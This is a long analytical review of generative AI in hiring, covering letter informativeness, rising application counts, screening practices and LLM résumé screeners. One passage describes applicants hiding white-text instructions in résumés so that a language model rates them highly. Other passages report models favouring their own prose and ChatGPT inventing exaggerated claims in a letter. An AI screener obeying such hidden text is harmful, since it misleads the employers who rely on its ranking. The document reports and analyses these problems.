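ChatGPT made evaluators more accurate when they judged writers from countries where English is not a main language, such as France, Mexico and South Korea. By the logarithmic measure, it cut errors by about 16% for these writers but raised them by about 19% for writers from English-speaking countries. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* suggests that experts with limited English still know their field's technical terms, so they can ask ChatGPT for the right things and recognise a good answer, while non-experts with limited English can do neither. Here the tool helps strong applicants most, and so helps employers too. The other measure of accuracy moved in the same direction but not clearly, so the result needs repeating.

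### When help makes ability clearer

The strongest experimental evidence that writing help can be harmless predates ChatGPT. In June and July 2021, Wiles and colleagues studied 480,948 people signing up to a large online labor market. They gave a random half of them an error-correcting assistant for the profile, about 70 words long, that serves as a résumé on the site.

People with the assistant made 5% fewer errors. They applied for no more jobs and asked for no higher pay, so any change in their success came from how employers responded. In their first month, 3.3% of them found work, compared with 3.1% of those without it, an increase of 8%. Those hired also earned 10% more per hour, though that estimate is less certain. Employers were just as likely to hire them again, and rated them 8.56 out of 10 on average, against 8.63 for the others, a difference small enough to be chance.

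Wiles and colleagues favor the clarity view because employers would have been disappointed if the signaling view were right. In their model, some able workers describe their abilities badly. Suppose that 40 of 100 new workers are able and worth $20 an hour, while the rest are worth $10. If 20 of the able ones write clear résumés, employers pay them $20. The other 80 look alike, so employers pay them the average of $12.50. If an assistant helps ten more able workers write clearly, their pay rises to $20 and the average for the remaining 70 falls to about $11.40, so the least able workers lose a little. In both cases, employers pay each group what its workers are worth on average, so they aren't disappointed.

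The ratings support this less strongly than they seem to, because only about 8 in every 108 hires in the assisted group were extra, and the other 100 would have happened anyway. If those 100 workers received the usual rating of 8.63, an average of 8.56 implies that the extra eight averaged about 7.7. Wiles and colleagues calculate that the extra hires are unlikely to have been as much as 2.4 points worse than the rest, but they could well have been one point worse. Wiles and colleagues also disclose that the labor market funded two of the three researchers, and it has an interest in tools that get more people hired.

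The explanation assumes that less able workers can't write a convincing résumé however hard they try, because they have no relevant experience to describe. That is reasonable if a tool only corrects what people have written, but it fails if the tool can invent a plausible account of someone's skills and the employer can't check the facts. Wiles and colleagues themselves expected more capable writing tools to "ruin" writing as a signal of ability.

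Clearer writing should also matter most when bad writing hides good work. More than 80% of the people in the 2021 experiment were in countries where English is not the native language, and the profiles written without help had about eight errors per 100 words. The Dutch students, who had all studied in English, made fewer than three per 100 words. In writing jobs, a corrected text hides some of the skill the employer is paying for, and the 2021 experiment included too few hired writers to show how employers fared with them.

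Generative tools may not make letters clearer. On the Flesch scale, where a higher score means easier reading, the Dutch students' own letters averaged 36 and those written with ChatGPT 3.5 averaged about 32. The letters that newer models wrote for Pagan and colleagues scored between 6 and 21.

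## How far AI explains the rise in application numbers

The recruiters in these experiments read a few letters each, but recruiters at work complain at least as much about how many they receive as about what the letters say. In June 2025 the New York Times reported that applications through LinkedIn had risen 45% in a year to 11,000 a minute. *Job Seekers* (Jackson 2025) quotes the article's statement that generative AI tools were "contributing to the deluge". If AI caused most of the rise, employers have a second new problem besides less informative letters, but if a weak job market caused it, many of the extra applications would have come anyway.

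### Recent counts and who publishes them

LinkedIn's 45% rise is for the whole site, so it also reflects any growth in users or job listings. The rate per minute varies too. *Recruiters are ‘drinking through a fire hose’ of job applications, experts say* (Caldwell, 2025) cites a LinkedIn representative's figure of nearly 9,500 applications a minute in October 2025, with the same 45% yearly rise. LinkedIn's number of US applicants per open role is more useful to an employer, and HR Dive reports that it doubled between spring 2022 and January 2026.

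Most other counts come from firms that sell software for handling applications, such as Greenhouse, Ashby, Employ and Gem, which gain customers when employers feel overwhelmed. Ashby's study, *Recruiter Productivity* (Perry, 2026), also promotes the firm's AI screening and fraud detection. The counts come from customers' records, so they are probably right for those customers, but one firm's customers may not resemble another's. The Institute of Student Employers (ISE), a British association of graduate recruiters, has less to sell and surveys employers every year. Its latest results are in ISE (2026), while Fortune (2026) reports Greenhouse's and HR Dive reports Employ's.

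| Source | What it counts | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISE, British graduate jobs | Applications per vacancy | 86 in 2022–23 | 141 in 2026 |
| Perry, Ashby's customers | Applications per hire | 121 in early 2021 | 291 in early 2026 |
| HR Dive, Employ's customers | Applications per job | 207 in 2024 | 258 in 2025 |
| Fortune, Greenhouse's customers | Applications per advert | not given | about 254 in 2026 |
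| Galdin and Silbert, Freelancer.com | Applications per job | 29 before ChatGPT | 63 after |

Some employers report much higher numbers. The founder of the startup Paces told The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, that 23,000 people had applied in 30 days for eight jobs in New York.

Average application numbers can mislead. When ISE first reported 140 applications per vacancy, HRreview's *Graduate job applications hit record high* added that employers had received over 1.2 million applications for about 17,000 jobs, which is only about 71 each. The gap probably arises because ISE averages the employers' own ratios, so a small firm with many applications per vacancy counts as much as a large firm with few. Counts per recruiter can mislead too. Gem's *The 2026 recruiting benchmarks report is almost here* reports that each recruiter handles 93% more applications than in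 2021, but also manages 40% more open roles. Applications per role therefore rose by about 38%, and the rest of the increase comes from having fewer recruiters per role.

Axios (2026) cites Greenhouse data in which 18% to 22% of posted jobs are "ghost jobs" that the company is not trying to fill. People waste effort applying for these, but if the share stays constant, ghost jobs have little effect on how fast application numbers grow.

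### Splitting the rise into its parts

The number of applications an employer receives depends on three things:

applications per vacancy = job-seekers × applications each ÷ vacancies

Suppose 100 people are looking for work, each sends 20 applications, and there are 40 vacancies. That makes 50 applications per vacancy. If ten of the vacancies disappear, the same 2,000 applications come to 67 per vacancy, a rise of a third with no AI and no extra applications. If each person then sends 26 applications, there are 87 per vacancy.

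In this example, the lost vacancies add 17 and the extra applications add 20. If people had started sending more applications before the vacancies disappeared, the extra applications would have added 15 and the lost vacancies 22. Because the two effects multiply, nobody can calculate AI's exact share of the rise, even with perfect data. The best possible estimate is a range, and here each cause accounts for roughly half.

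LinkedIn counted total applications, which don't depend directly on the number of vacancies. The 100 people send 2,000 applications whether there are 40 vacancies or 30. LinkedIn's 45% rise must therefore come from more people applying on the site or from each person applying more often. A shortage of jobs can contribute only by causing one of these changes.

The Freelancer.com data contain all three parts.

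| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who applied | 92,048 | 134,431 | 1.46 |
| Applications per worker | 10.4 | 12.8 | 1.23 |
| Jobs | 33,112 | 27,500 | 0.83 |
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 | 2.17 |

Most of the fall in jobs is due to the earlier period covering about 23 months and the later one about 20. Employers posted only about 4% fewer jobs per month, so nearly all of the rise came from the workers.

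The modest rise in applications per worker is misleading too. The share of workers who had never won a job on the site grew from 71% to 84%, and these workers pull the average down because they send few applications. Galdin and Silbert's published shares imply that these newcomers went from about 1.8 applications each to 3.2, while workers who had won a job went from about 32 to 62. These averages are rough, since a newcomer who wins a job changes groups, but both groups seem to have sent almost twice as many applications each, in a shorter period.

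The site's own AI tool can't account for most of the rise in applications per job. Workers used it for 14% of applications after ChatGPT's release. Even if none of those applications would have existed without the tool, they make up only about 9 of the 34 extra applications per job. Workers may have used ChatGPT itself for many of the others, but the data don't record that.

Cui and colleagues also saw no large increase in bids when the tool arrived in April 2023. In their sample, which covers somewhat different jobs, the average job drew 51 bids between January and September of that year. They suggest that the site's monthly limits on bids may have held the number back, which is plausible because active workers with access to the tool were already sending about 80 a month, close to the Plus plan's limit. The tool's small effect on volume here is therefore weak evidence about ordinary vacancies,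 which have no such limit.

### How much the job market explains

LinkedIn's comparison starts in spring 2022, near the peak of the American hiring boom after the pandemic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 12 million job openings then and about 7 million in late 2025. If the same people had kept sending the same number of applications, that fall alone would have raised applications per opening by about 70%. Unemployment also rose over the period. Together, these changes could account for most of the doubling LinkedIn reported, so the doubling is not in itself a sign of AI. The national figures fit LinkedIn only loosely, though, because it lists mainly office jobs and many of its applicants already have work.

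Ashby's records also suggest that AI was not the main cause. Codell (2023) found in *Applications Per Job* that weekly applications per job tripled between January 2021 and April 2023, mostly at American technology companies. ChatGPT had been out for only five months by the end of that period, and applications for business roles had begun rising during 2022. Codell attributed the increase to a shortage of openings and the layoffs of 150,000 American tech workers in 2022, and did not mention AI. A later update put the growth from January 2021 to January 2024 at 3.1 times for business jobs and 2.6 times for technical ones, close to the figure nine months earlier. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to Ashby's *EMEA Recruiter Productivity*, applications per hire rose sharply from 2022 into 2023 and have stayed level since. If AI were the main cause, the numbers should have kept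 rising as the tools improved and more people used them.

British graduate recruitment followed a different course.

| Recruitment year | Applications per graduate vacancy |
|---|---|
| 2002–03 | 38 |
| 2021 survey | 91 |
| 2022–23 | 86 |
| 2023–24 | 140 |
| 2024–25 | 140 |
| 2026 survey | 141 |

The 2021 figure was a record, up 17% in a year, although Bdaily's *Competition for graduate jobs reaches a record high* (2021) reports that the number of graduate jobs had grown by 9%. New graduates were competing with 2020 graduates, who had left university during the lockdown slump. The figure can therefore rise sharply in a year without generative AI. But it had slipped back by 2022–23, then rose by 59% the next year, the first full recruitment season after ChatGPT's release.

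Falling vacancies can't have caused a jump of that size, because employers would have had to cut graduate jobs by 37% in a single year. When the market contracted in 2025, the cut was 8%. Most of the jump must have come from students sending more applications each, or from more people applying. AI is a plausible cause, but so are one-click forms. ISE names LinkedIn's Easy Apply button and says that many employers had stopped asking for minimum A-level grades, which lets more people apply.

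In the following year, employers reported that applications per hire rose by 14% on average. An 8% fall in vacancies would raise applications per hire by about 9% if total applications stayed the same, which leaves about 5% for other causes. The calculation is approximate because ISE's headline average stayed at 140 that year, presumably because a different mix of employers answered the survey.

*The application explosion* (Tyler, 2026), an article by ISE's head of insights, lists four causes of the rise: the tighter market, students who apply first and decide later whether they want the job, AI, and employers' efforts to widen access. Some students also send several applications to the same firm, so the 140 applications come from fewer than 140 people. Tyler notes that 22% of employers received more applications with no change in their number of vacancies. The job market could still be the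 cause, since a student who finds fewer openings at one firm will apply to another that is still hiring.

American students are also sending more applications. Central Washington University's *What 2025 taught us about the labor market* (2026) reports 23 applications per full-time job for the class of 2026, compared with 11 for the class of 2023.

On these figures, the job market probably explains most of the rise in applications per American vacancy since 2021 or 2022. In British graduate recruitment, students' behaviour explains more, and AI may be a large part of that. LinkedIn's 45% rise also needs an explanation other than vacancies, but it is hard to reconcile with the level figures from Ashby and ISE. Some of the rise may come from people switching to LinkedIn from other ways of applying.

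### Why each applicant sends more

Applicants respond to each other as well as to employers. In the example where 100 people each send 20 applications for 40 vacancies, each of the 2,000 applications has a 2% chance of success, and each person can expect 0.4 of a job on average. When vacancies fall to 30, the chance drops to 1.5%, and a person has to send about 27 applications to get back to 0.4. But if everybody sends 26, the chance falls to about 1.2%, and each person can expect only 0.3 of a job because there are 30 jobs for 100 people. Someone who still sends 20 can expect only 0.23.

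Each applicant has a reason to send more applications, but applicants as a group gain nothing when everyone does. The time each application takes limits how many applications people send. Suppose a job is worth 100 hours of effort to an applicant and an application takes two hours. Applying is worthwhile as long as the chance of getting the job is above 2%, so people stop at about 50 applications per vacancy. If a tool cuts the time to half an hour, applying is worthwhile down to a chance of 0.5%, or 200 applications per vacancy. A weak job market also raises the limit, because it makes each job worth more effort. The two explanations don't really compete, because scarce jobs give people a reason to send more applications and the tools give them the time to do so.

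On Freelancer.com, employers filled jobs at 97% of the earlier rate after ChatGPT's release, but an application's chance of winning fell to 45% of its earlier level. Surveys elsewhere fit this pattern. HRO Today reports LinkedIn data in which 37% of job-seekers say they are applying to more jobs than ever and hearing back less. In a Greenhouse survey that Fortune (2025) describes, nearly half said they were sending more applications that year. Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, called the situation an "AI doom loop".

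Neil Webster, who runs the hiring-software firm Employment Hero in New Zealand, gave a similar account in *Applicants 'ghosted' as AI floods job market* (Edmunds, 2026). He said people who once applied for four or five jobs at a time can now apply for 20 or 30, "in a bit of a production line". Unemployment is also at its highest since 2015.

Application numbers have not kept rising, however. Applications per hire among Ashby's customers peaked at 319 in late 2024 and had fallen to 291 by early 2026, and ISE's figure has barely moved in three surveys. People may be running out of vacancies they could plausibly fill. Some employers also close adverts early, which limits applications even if just as many people want to apply.

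### Tools that apply automatically

An applicant who uses a generative writing tool still has to find the job and submit the application. Automatic application tools search for vacancies, fill in the forms and submit them, and the applicant may never see the adverts. Chait told Fortune that for about $20 a person can buy a tool advertised as applying to every job on Greenhouse, which had 175,000 live at the time. Joanna Pennell of Pineapple Recruitment, a British agency, says in The Global Recruiter's *AI-driven CVs Create Recruitment Headache* (2026) that bots let job-seekers send hundreds of CVs in minutes. Perry writes that many of Ashby's customers are seeing more applications from automated tools.

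None of them gives the share of applications that the tools send, but a few users could be enough to make a difference. Suppose 1,000 people on a job site send 20 applications each, and then 20 of them each buy a tool that sends 500 instead. The total rises 48%, from 20,000 to 29,600, though 98% of people behave as before. A surge like LinkedIn's could therefore come from a small minority, and surveys of typical job-seekers would miss it.

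Automation is also older than generative AI. Galdin and Silbert could not measure a plausible reading time for about 40% of Freelancer.com applications before ChatGPT's release, often because the worker had apparently never opened the job post. They think these workers were probably collecting posts with their own programs. After the release, the share was about 24%. If they are right, automated applying was common on the site by 2022 and then became a smaller share of applications.

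There is almost no evidence on whether automatic applications succeed. The nearest comparison is the letters that Freelancer.com's tool wrote, most of which workers sent within a minute. About one in 227 won an offer. Gem finds that 0.5% of ordinary applicants, or one in 200, are hired. If automatic applications did as well, 500 of them would give a 92% chance of at least one job. If they did only a tenth as well, 500 would still give a 22% chance, for $20 and very little time. These figures assume that each application succeeds or fails independently, which overstates the chances, since a weak applicant will be weak everywhere. Even so, the tool could be worth buying when nearly every application it sends wastes an employer's time.

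### What data would settle AI's share

Researchers need records, starting well before 2022, of how many applications each person sent per month, whether a person or a program submitted them, and how many different people applied for each vacancy. Job sites already hold most of this data. Researchers could use the years before ChatGPT to estimate how applications respond to unemployment and vacancies in each occupation, then predict the later numbers from that relationship. Any excess over the prediction would be an upper limit on AI's effect, since one-click forms spread over some of the same years and could explain part of it.

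A site could separate the two with an experiment that would give a writing tool to everyone in some randomly chosen cities or occupations and to nobody in the others. Choosing individuals at random, as Wiles and colleagues did with their error-correcting assistant, would not measure the escalation, because people without the tool would also start sending more applications once their rivals did.

A recovery in hiring would provide an easier test. Applications per vacancy should fall as vacancies return if the job market caused the rise, but may stay high if people have got used to sending 30 letters in an evening with AI. The early signs are ambiguous. Gem's customers hired 8.3% more people than a year earlier, though still 30% fewer than in 2021, and ISE's employers reported in October 2026 that graduate jobs had stabilised while applications stayed at their record level.

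## How employers screen a large pile of applications

An employer who spends one minute on each application needs a little over four hours to get through 250 and almost 17 hours to get through 1,000. A recruiter with 20 open jobs and 250 applications for each would need 83 hours, or about two working weeks, before speaking to any applicants. Few recruiters have that time, so they use quicker methods to decide which applications to spend a minute reading.

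### From eligibility questions to a shortlist

Many employers collect applications in an applicant tracking system, a database that stores them and tracks their progress. The form often begins with eligibility questions, such as whether the applicant may work in the country or holds a particular licence, and the system can set aside anyone who gives a disqualifying answer. Employers can also filter by résumé content. *Applicant Tracking Systems Aren’t Excluding Job Applicants*, an article by HiringThing, which sells such a system, cites a Harvard Business School study in which 49% of companies dropped applicants with a gap of six months or more between jobs. In the same study, 88% of employers said they turned away skilled, qualified people who did not match the criteria exactly.

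Eligibility questions take almost none of the employer's time, but they help only if applicants answer honestly and the requirement matters for the job. AI has probably not made them much less useful, because ticking a box was already easy. Some employers have relaxed these requirements, including the British graduate recruiters who stopped asking for minimum A-level grades, which leaves them more applications to sort in other ways.

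The system then sorts the remaining applications, perhaps by date, keywords or a score. A recruiter starts at the top, looks at each one briefly, stops after finding enough good candidates and shortlists the best for interview. Chait, of Greenhouse, says that only five applications in 100 reach an interview (Kitson, 2026, *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*). For a job with 250 applications, that is 12 or 13 people.

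Employers may have been just as selective before ChatGPT. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024), first drafted in August 2020, studied almost 90,000 applications to one Fortune 500 company. According to the MIT Sloan School of Management, the company rejected about 95% of applicants when it first screened their résumés. One company can't represent all employers, but its applicants had the same one-in-20 chance of getting past the résumé stage that Chait now describes as a crisis.

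### Where recruiters stop reading

Recruiters often stop long before the end of the pile. ClearanceJobs (2026), a careers site, describes interviews in which recruiters said they often have to pause or take down an advert once they have a strong early batch of applications. More than half said that applying within the first two or three days greatly improves an application's chance of being seen. Customer service and remote jobs often pass 1,000 applications within a week.

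Recruiters who stop reading once they have enough good candidates avoid much of the extra work when application volume rises. Suppose a recruiter spends a minute on each application and wants five people to interview. If one applicant in ten is good enough, the recruiter will find the fifth after about 50 minutes, whether 250 people have applied or 1,000. The extra applications add to the recruiter's reading time only if they are worse than the rest. If they reduce the share of good applicants to one in 40, the recruiter has to read about 200 applications, which takes more than three hours. Recruiters who complain about volume may therefore be complaining mostly about the quality of the extra applications.

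The best data on how many applications employers consider come from Freelancer.com, where Galdin and Silbert inferred from employers' clicks which proposals they had read. If an employer opened, pinned or replied to a proposal, the researchers assumed that the employer had considered it and probably also those ranked above it at the time. They also treated early and highly ranked proposals as more likely to be considered. By this measure, employers considered about 12 of the 29 proposals for an average job before ChatGPT and about 17 of 63 afterwards.

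The number of proposals per job rose by 34, but employers looked at only five more. If each one takes a minute to review, that adds five minutes of work per job. The increase affected applicants more, because the share of proposals that employers considered fell from about 41% to 27%.

### Rank and order of arrival

The figures for considered applications help explain why an applicant's chance of winning a job on Freelancer.com fell by more than half. Proposals became about a third less likely to be considered, and those that were considered became about a third less likely to win, because each competed with 16 others instead of 11. Together, the two drops reduce an applicant's chance to about 45% of what it was, which matches the fall that Galdin and Silbert found.

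The ranking depends mostly on a worker's record, so it did little to help applicants who put effort into their proposals. Before ChatGPT, employers were, if anything, slightly less likely to consider proposals with higher tailoring scores (the correlation was −0.08). A good record helped a worker twice, by moving the proposal up the list and by impressing the employer. Galdin and Silbert estimated that one standard deviation of reputation was worth $48.71 across all proposals, but $27.96 among those that employers considered. Some of that gap arises because they used reputation to infer which proposals employers had probably considered.

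Where recruiters read in order of arrival, applying early matters more than a track record. On Freelancer.com, before ChatGPT, half of proposals arrived within 11 minutes of the job post, and afterwards half arrived within nine. Applications for ordinary vacancies arrive more slowly, but an applicant who spends a weekend on a letter may send it after the recruiter has stopped reading. An automatic application tool can apply as soon as the advert appears. In a Greenhouse survey that UNLEASH (2025) describes, 22% of candidates said they used bots to apply. The figure comes from a software seller and seems high, but if even a fraction of it is right, these applications could fill the front of many queues.

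Long queues also reduce the reward for tailoring. In the earlier worked example, a tailored letter was worth two hours of an applicant's time, and a suited applicant could write one in an hour. If the chance that anyone reads the letter falls from 41% to 27%, it is worth only about an hour and 20 minutes. If the chance falls by more than half, the letter is worth less than the hour it takes, so suited applicants stop tailoring and employers can no longer pick them out. A large enough rise in applications could make letters useless as a signal even if nobody used AI to write them. One-click applying might have done this at some employers years before ChatGPT.

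### The claim that software rejects three-quarters of résumés

Job-seekers often hear that applicant tracking systems reject 75% of résumés before a person sees them. Christine Assaf, a human resources specialist, tried to find the source after a speaker repeated the figure at a presentation. Assaf (2020) recounts in *your job application was rejected by a human, not a computer* that the speaker had relied on an article by TopResume, which sells résumé writing. That article cited Forbes, which gave no source. Two other articles, one by the broadcaster CNBC, credited Preptel, a company that sold help with résumés and so gained from the fear that software would reject them. Preptel went out of business in August 2013.

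Assaf found no Preptel study behind the number. She also searched academic journals and found no study that measured how many résumés the systems reject. A year after Preptel closed, Fortune (2014) was still passing on its advice about which typefaces the software could read.

Recruiters mostly deny that their software works this way. BetaNews' *Study debunks viral claim that AI filters out most job applicants* reports that Enhancv, another seller of résumé tools, interviewed 25 American recruiters and human resources staff, and 23 of them (92%) said their systems do not automatically reject résumés for their formatting or content. Those interviewed worked in fields from healthcare to publishing and used more than ten of the main systems (Williams, 2025, *Study reveals ATS rarely auto-rejects CVs, debunks 75% myth*). The sample is very small, but Enhancv had little to gain from this result,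 since the myth helps to sell résumé tools.

No study supports the 75% figure, but some of the people who debunk it overstate how many résumés people read. Assaf told HiringThing that a person reviews "most if not all" of them. On Freelancer.com after ChatGPT, employers seem to have ignored about 73% of proposals, which is close to the discredited figure. Employers hadn't read that far down the list; the site's software had not rejected those proposals.

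The University of Washington's *Why You Didn't Hear Back* (2025), a careers-office article, argues that ranking an applicant low has the same result as rejecting them, because nobody reviews low-ranked candidates. In a US lawsuit filed in 2023 against the software company Workday, a Black job-seeker named Mobley, who had applied for hundreds of jobs, alleges that the company's system repeatedly rejected him without passing his applications on to recruiters.

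A survey in Michelle (2026), *81% Of Job Seekers Rejected Without Human Contact*, found that more than 80% of American job-seekers had received a rejection without speaking to an interviewer. This doesn't settle how many applications go unread, because one would expect the same result if employers read every application and interviewed one applicant in 20.

### Software that recommends candidates

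Some employers use software for the first round of screening. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. The hiring-software company pymetrics scored these applications between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played up to 16 online games that measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5, and employers were unlikely to consider them further.

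The average position drew 2,404 applications, which would take 40 hours to read at a minute each. Reading only the recommended ones would still take about 23 hours. Almost all of these people applied before ChatGPT existed, so large employers already had more applications than they could read, and some were using a filter that no cover letter could influence. For such employers, AI-written applications seem to continue an existing problem.

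The games create a different problem, because the same results can count against an applicant at many employers. Pymetrics screened applicants for many companies, used twelve of the same games for every position, and reused an applicant's results for 330 days. Of people who applied for ten positions, 4% got "do not recommend" from all ten, more than chance would explain. In a simulation, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, instead of the ten needed if the decisions had been independent. Screening software can therefore give people a reason to apply more widely, which adds to the volume of applications that led employers to buy the software.

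Bommasani and colleagues also found that, for about 11% of positions, the software recommended Black applicants at less than four-fifths the rate of the group with the highest rate, which is the usual US threshold for investigating discrimination. They did not test whether people who did well in the games did the job better.

Li and colleagues tested whether software could choose better than recruiters, using a Fortune 500 company's résumés. Most screening software learns from past hires and favors people who resemble them. Their algorithm also ranks applicants higher when it is less certain about them. Suppose two applicants each seem to have a 10% chance of turning out well, but the company has hired hundreds of people like the first and hardly any like the second. The second applicant's true chance might be 2% or 25%, and the company can find out only by interviewing such people, so the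 algorithm ranks that applicant higher. They found that it chose better candidates for interview than the company had, and a more diverse group.

That comparison depends partly on estimates, because nobody knows how the 95% the company rejected would have done in an interview. The résumés also date from before ChatGPT. Better prose should hardly affect an algorithm that relies on facts such as degrees and past employers, but if the algorithm relies on wording, applicants can now change that in seconds.

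### Language models as readers

Language models read the wording of a résumé, and they can judge the same candidate differently when it changes. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented candidates at known levels of competence and wrote several résumés for each, varying the wording, structure and polish. They discarded any version that changed the evidence of competence. Across six set-ups with freely downloadable models, how well a model identified stronger candidates was a poor predictor of whether it would judge the same candidate consistently. Using the format that a model was trained on made several models more accurate, but their decisions still changed with the presentation.

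An applicant might therefore gain from rewording a résumé without adding any facts, which generative writing tools make easy. The choice of tool may matter too. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models favor résumés they wrote themselves over equivalent ones written by people or other models. In a related result, AI evaluators in the experiment by Pagan and colleagues preferred application letters written by certain models.

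This could hurt both employers and careful applicants. Suppose an employer ranks 250 applications with a popular model and reads the top 50. If the model scores its own prose slightly higher, more applicants who used it will make the top 50, and some good applicants who wrote their own letters will fall below the cutoff and go unread. The Dutch recruiters, by contrast, gave strong letters better marks when they knew that the student had worked alone. But recruiters can reward unaided writing only if the software ranks it high enough for them to read.

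It is hard to know how often such software picks the right person. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) notes that most research compares how models treat demographic groups and leaves out whether they choose the better candidate. Studies that do measure accuracy compare the model's choices with human ratings or past hires, both of which can reflect recruiters' mistakes. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) avoids this problem by testing models on résumés generated to contain exactly the qualifications required in 14 Indian job adverts, in fields including medicine, law and education, on the principle that a model should at least shortlist these.

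Employers have begun to rely on this software without much confidence in it. In 2025, Greenhouse surveyed more than 4,100 job-seekers, recruiters and hiring managers in four countries, and 53% of the American recruiters said that AI or an applicant tracking system carried out screening checks, according to UNLEASH's *Greenhouse*. Only 21% of recruiters were very confident that they weren't wrongly rejecting qualified candidates, according to HRTech Edge, and 8% did not know what their software prioritised.

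Some applicants try to manipulate the software by hiding instructions in a résumé, for example in white text on a white background, which a person won't notice but a language model will read. Kitson reports that 25% of employers in Britain and Ireland had seen such hidden text, according to Greenhouse's 2026 survey. The equivalent for older software would have been invisible keywords, but a language model can also follow a hidden instruction to rate the candidate highly.

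### Rejecting applications that look machine-written

In November 2026, TechRadar reported that 90% of recruiters admit turning away real candidates they thought were AI (Cawley, 2026, *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people*). The figure comes from a Greenhouse survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in the United States, Britain, Ireland, Germany and Australia, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026). Kitson reports that 89% of the 500 respondents in Britain and Ireland believed they had turned away real candidates whose applications seemed fake or AI-generated. Neither account explains how Greenhouse found its respondents.

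The figure is a share of recruiters, so it doesn't show how many candidates lost out. A recruiter who wrongly rejected one person counts the same as one who wrongly rejected hundreds, and most people who handle thousands of applications could assume they had made the mistake at least once. They would rarely know, because recruiters don't usually learn anything more about the people they reject. Greenhouse also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI-led interviews, which Chait recommended as the remedy. The survey is good evidence that recruiters worry about rejecting real people, but poor evidence of how often they do.

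In the Dutch experiment, recruiters recognised AI text no better than chance. Suppose 120 of 200 applicants used AI, and a recruiter who can't tell which ones rejects half the letters for seeming AI-written. On average, the recruiter rejects 60 applicants who used AI and wrongly rejects 40 who didn't, and 60% of the remaining letters are still AI-written. Rejecting half the letters at random would have the same effect.

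Better detection might not improve hiring. A recruiter who could identify every AI-written letter would learn how applicants wrote their letters, which matters for some jobs and hardly at all for others. If most good applicants use AI, a strict ban would exclude most of them.

Cawley (2026), in *Neither side thinks hiring is working*, reports that young job-seekers are rewriting their CVs because they worry about sounding like AI. People who wrote every word themselves have the same reason to do this as people who used a chatbot. Applicants may now spend hours removing phrases that sound like a machine instead of reading about the employer, and the employer learns nothing from that effort.

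### False claims and false identities

Surveys tend to combine problems that need different remedies. Fortune reports that 65% of American hiring managers surveyed by Greenhouse had caught applicants using AI deceptively. That figure covers applicants who read answers from an AI-generated script, hid prompts in their résumés or appeared as deepfakes (AI-generated video of a face that isn't theirs). AI-polished text is milder than any of these, because a qualified person may have used a tool to describe real experience accurately, in which case the employer loses a signal but hasn't been lied to.

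Some applications make false claims about what the applicant can do or has done. UNLEASH reports that in Greenhouse's 2025 survey, 47% of candidates admitted embellishing their qualifications and 28% of American candidates used AI to fake work samples. In the 2026 survey, 55% of employers in Britain and Ireland had seen applicants claim skills they didn't have. People exaggerated on résumés long before language models, so the embellishing is mostly old, but AI tools add to it in two ways. They can produce a convincing work sample, which used to require some of the skill it was meant to prove. They can also exaggerate without being asked, as ChatGPT did in Berger's letter, and an applicant who sends the draft unread may not know what it claims. Detecting AI text doesn't identify false claims, because people can also write them by hand. Employers have to check the claims by calling a former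 employer or asking the applicant to do the task.

An applicant with a false identity is not who they claim to be, or does not exist. The Markup's *Hiring in an era of fake candidates, real scams and AI slop* (2026) describes how one advert for a remote job at the news site drew AI-written applications, an impersonator and a recruiter scam. American hiring managers in Greenhouse's 2025 survey named fake voices or backgrounds as one of the most common tactics, at 32%. Besides making a poor hire, the employer may give a stranger a salary and access to its systems and data. Chait told Fortune (2025) that the problem is too big for most human resources chiefs to handle alone and that companies need their security staff to help. Remote hiring makes this kind of fraud possible, so many employers now ask for an in-person final interview, and 39% of American hiring managers told Greenhouse that they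 were holding more interviews face to face.

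## What employers use when letters stop helping

Employers can interview only a few people for each job, so they still need a way to choose them. A substitute for the letter has to be easier for strong or keen applicants to provide than for others, even when everyone has AI. It also has to take employers little time or money per application.

### Work history and reviews

A record of past work is hard to fake when someone other than the applicant keeps it. On Freelancer.com, the link between reviews and callbacks grew by 22% as letters became less informative. Each review there comes from an employer who paid for a job, and reading the score takes a second. Checking a résumé takes longer because it means calling past employers.

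In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) use a model to explain why employers might fall back on records. In the model, an employer has a fixed number of jobs and sees every applicant's credentials and work history. It can also ask for a report, such as a cover letter or take-home assignment, about qualities the record doesn't show. Applicants can make these reports look better than they should, and some can do so with less effort than others. Qian and Yu call this skill manipulation ability, and it is much like the gaming ability in Frankel and Kartik's work. They assume that among applicants with similar records, this ability is unrelated to how well someone would do the job.

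Qian and Yu compare the best possible hiring rule with one that uses records alone, counting the value of the hires minus the effort applicants spend on inflating their reports. When manipulation ability varies widely, the advantage of using reports is roughly

gain from reports = D ÷ s

where s measures how widely manipulation ability varies and D depends on the job and the applicants. Doubling s halves the gain, and for a large enough s the best rule hires almost the same people as ranking applicants by their records.

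The argument depends on AI widening the differences between applicants. It probably does while some applicants use good tools and others use none, but the differences could shrink once everyone has similar tools.

Qian and Yu also count the time that applicants lose. An employer that cares only about whom it hires has no reason to drop a letter requirement that doesn't affect its choices. But in the worst case, the effort applicants put into their reports cancels out almost all the benefit they get from a chance at the job. That is a good argument for dropping letters that recruiters don't use.

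### Recommendations and referrals

Kessler, who declared the cover letter dead, proposes replacing it with the letter of recommendation. He argues in Knowledge at Wharton that recommendations were never hard to write, and that many recommenders use a template or ask the candidate for a first draft. In his view, recommendations are informative because recommenders risk their reputations, so it doesn't matter whether AI helped with the wording. If he recommended an unsuitable student, the firm would ignore him the next year.

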